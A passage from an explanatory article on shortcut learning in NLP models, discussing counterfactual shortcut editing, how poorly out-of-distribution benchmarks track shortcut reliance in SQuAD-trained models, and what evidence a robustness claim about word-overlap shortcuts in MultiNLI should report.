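The method needs a person to name the shortcut and its possible values, so it can't help with shortcuts that nobody has found. The main experiments also still had counterexamples in 5% of the training data, about 27 times the share in MultiNLI. The theory depends on this. Matton and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, setting the shortcut to s shifts the log-odds of the model's answer by

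λ(s) = log [ P(s | positive) / P(s | negative) ]

At 95%, the shift is about 2.9 in either direction, and averaging can still recover the correct ranking. With no counterexamples, one of the two probabilities is zero and the shift is infinite, so each edited version would give the same answer regardless of the rest of the text. Word overlap is also harder to edit than an opinion sentence because it is a relation between two sentences, so an editor would have to paraphrase the hypothesis without changing its meaning.

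### What a robustness claim should report

Testing on one extra dataset is not enough to show that a model is robust. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranks question-answering models trained on SQuAD, first by their accuracy on five other datasets that researchers often use to test generalization. It then ranks them by their reliance on five known shortcuts, measured as the drop in accuracy on SQuAD questions that the shortcut can't answer.

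They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation questions, 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, so the last two, which test generalization, were much worse guides to shortcut reliance than the ordinary in-distribution test. The other three generalization tests were somewhat better guides than the in-distribution test. Choosing the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that relies 23% more on shortcuts.

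Part of the reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA lost about 15% or 16% of their accuracy on questions that SQuAD's shortcuts can't answer, compared with about 3% for a model trained on SQuAD. So a model can gain accuracy on a new dataset by using the same shortcut. *Think Twice* found that some debiasing methods even increased reliance on a shortcut while improving accuracy on most other datasets. Both sets of results cover only question answering and a few known shortcuts.

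A claim that larger models are more robust to a particular shortcut should therefore include direct evidence about that shortcut:

- The number of counterexamples in the training data, with the exact definition and a count for each category. Published counts for word overlap in MultiNLI run from 261 to more than 782, and the categories differ by hundreds of pairs.
- Accuracy at each model size as researchers remove counterexamples, next to accuracy after removing equal numbers of random examples. Without these curves, a larger model's lead could come from better general skill.
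- Accuracy for each label. After Reif and Schwartz's deletions, RoBERTa-large averaged 51.4% on HANS, which looks like guessing, although it was predicting entailment for nearly every pair.
- The rule for choosing the final model. BERT kept improving on HANS long after its accuracy on MultiNLI had levelled off, so in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop.

MultiNLI's development set has only about 18 strict counterexamples, so accuracy on them has a standard error of up to 12 points. To choose a model well, researchers need a larger validation set of counterexamples, separate from the challenge set they use for the final score.

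Evidence about shortcuts that nobody has listed has to come from a search like that of Murray and colleagues, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring for every model size. Even then, a search that finds nothing in the largest model may have missed that model's shortcuts, because it tries only attributes from a fixed list.
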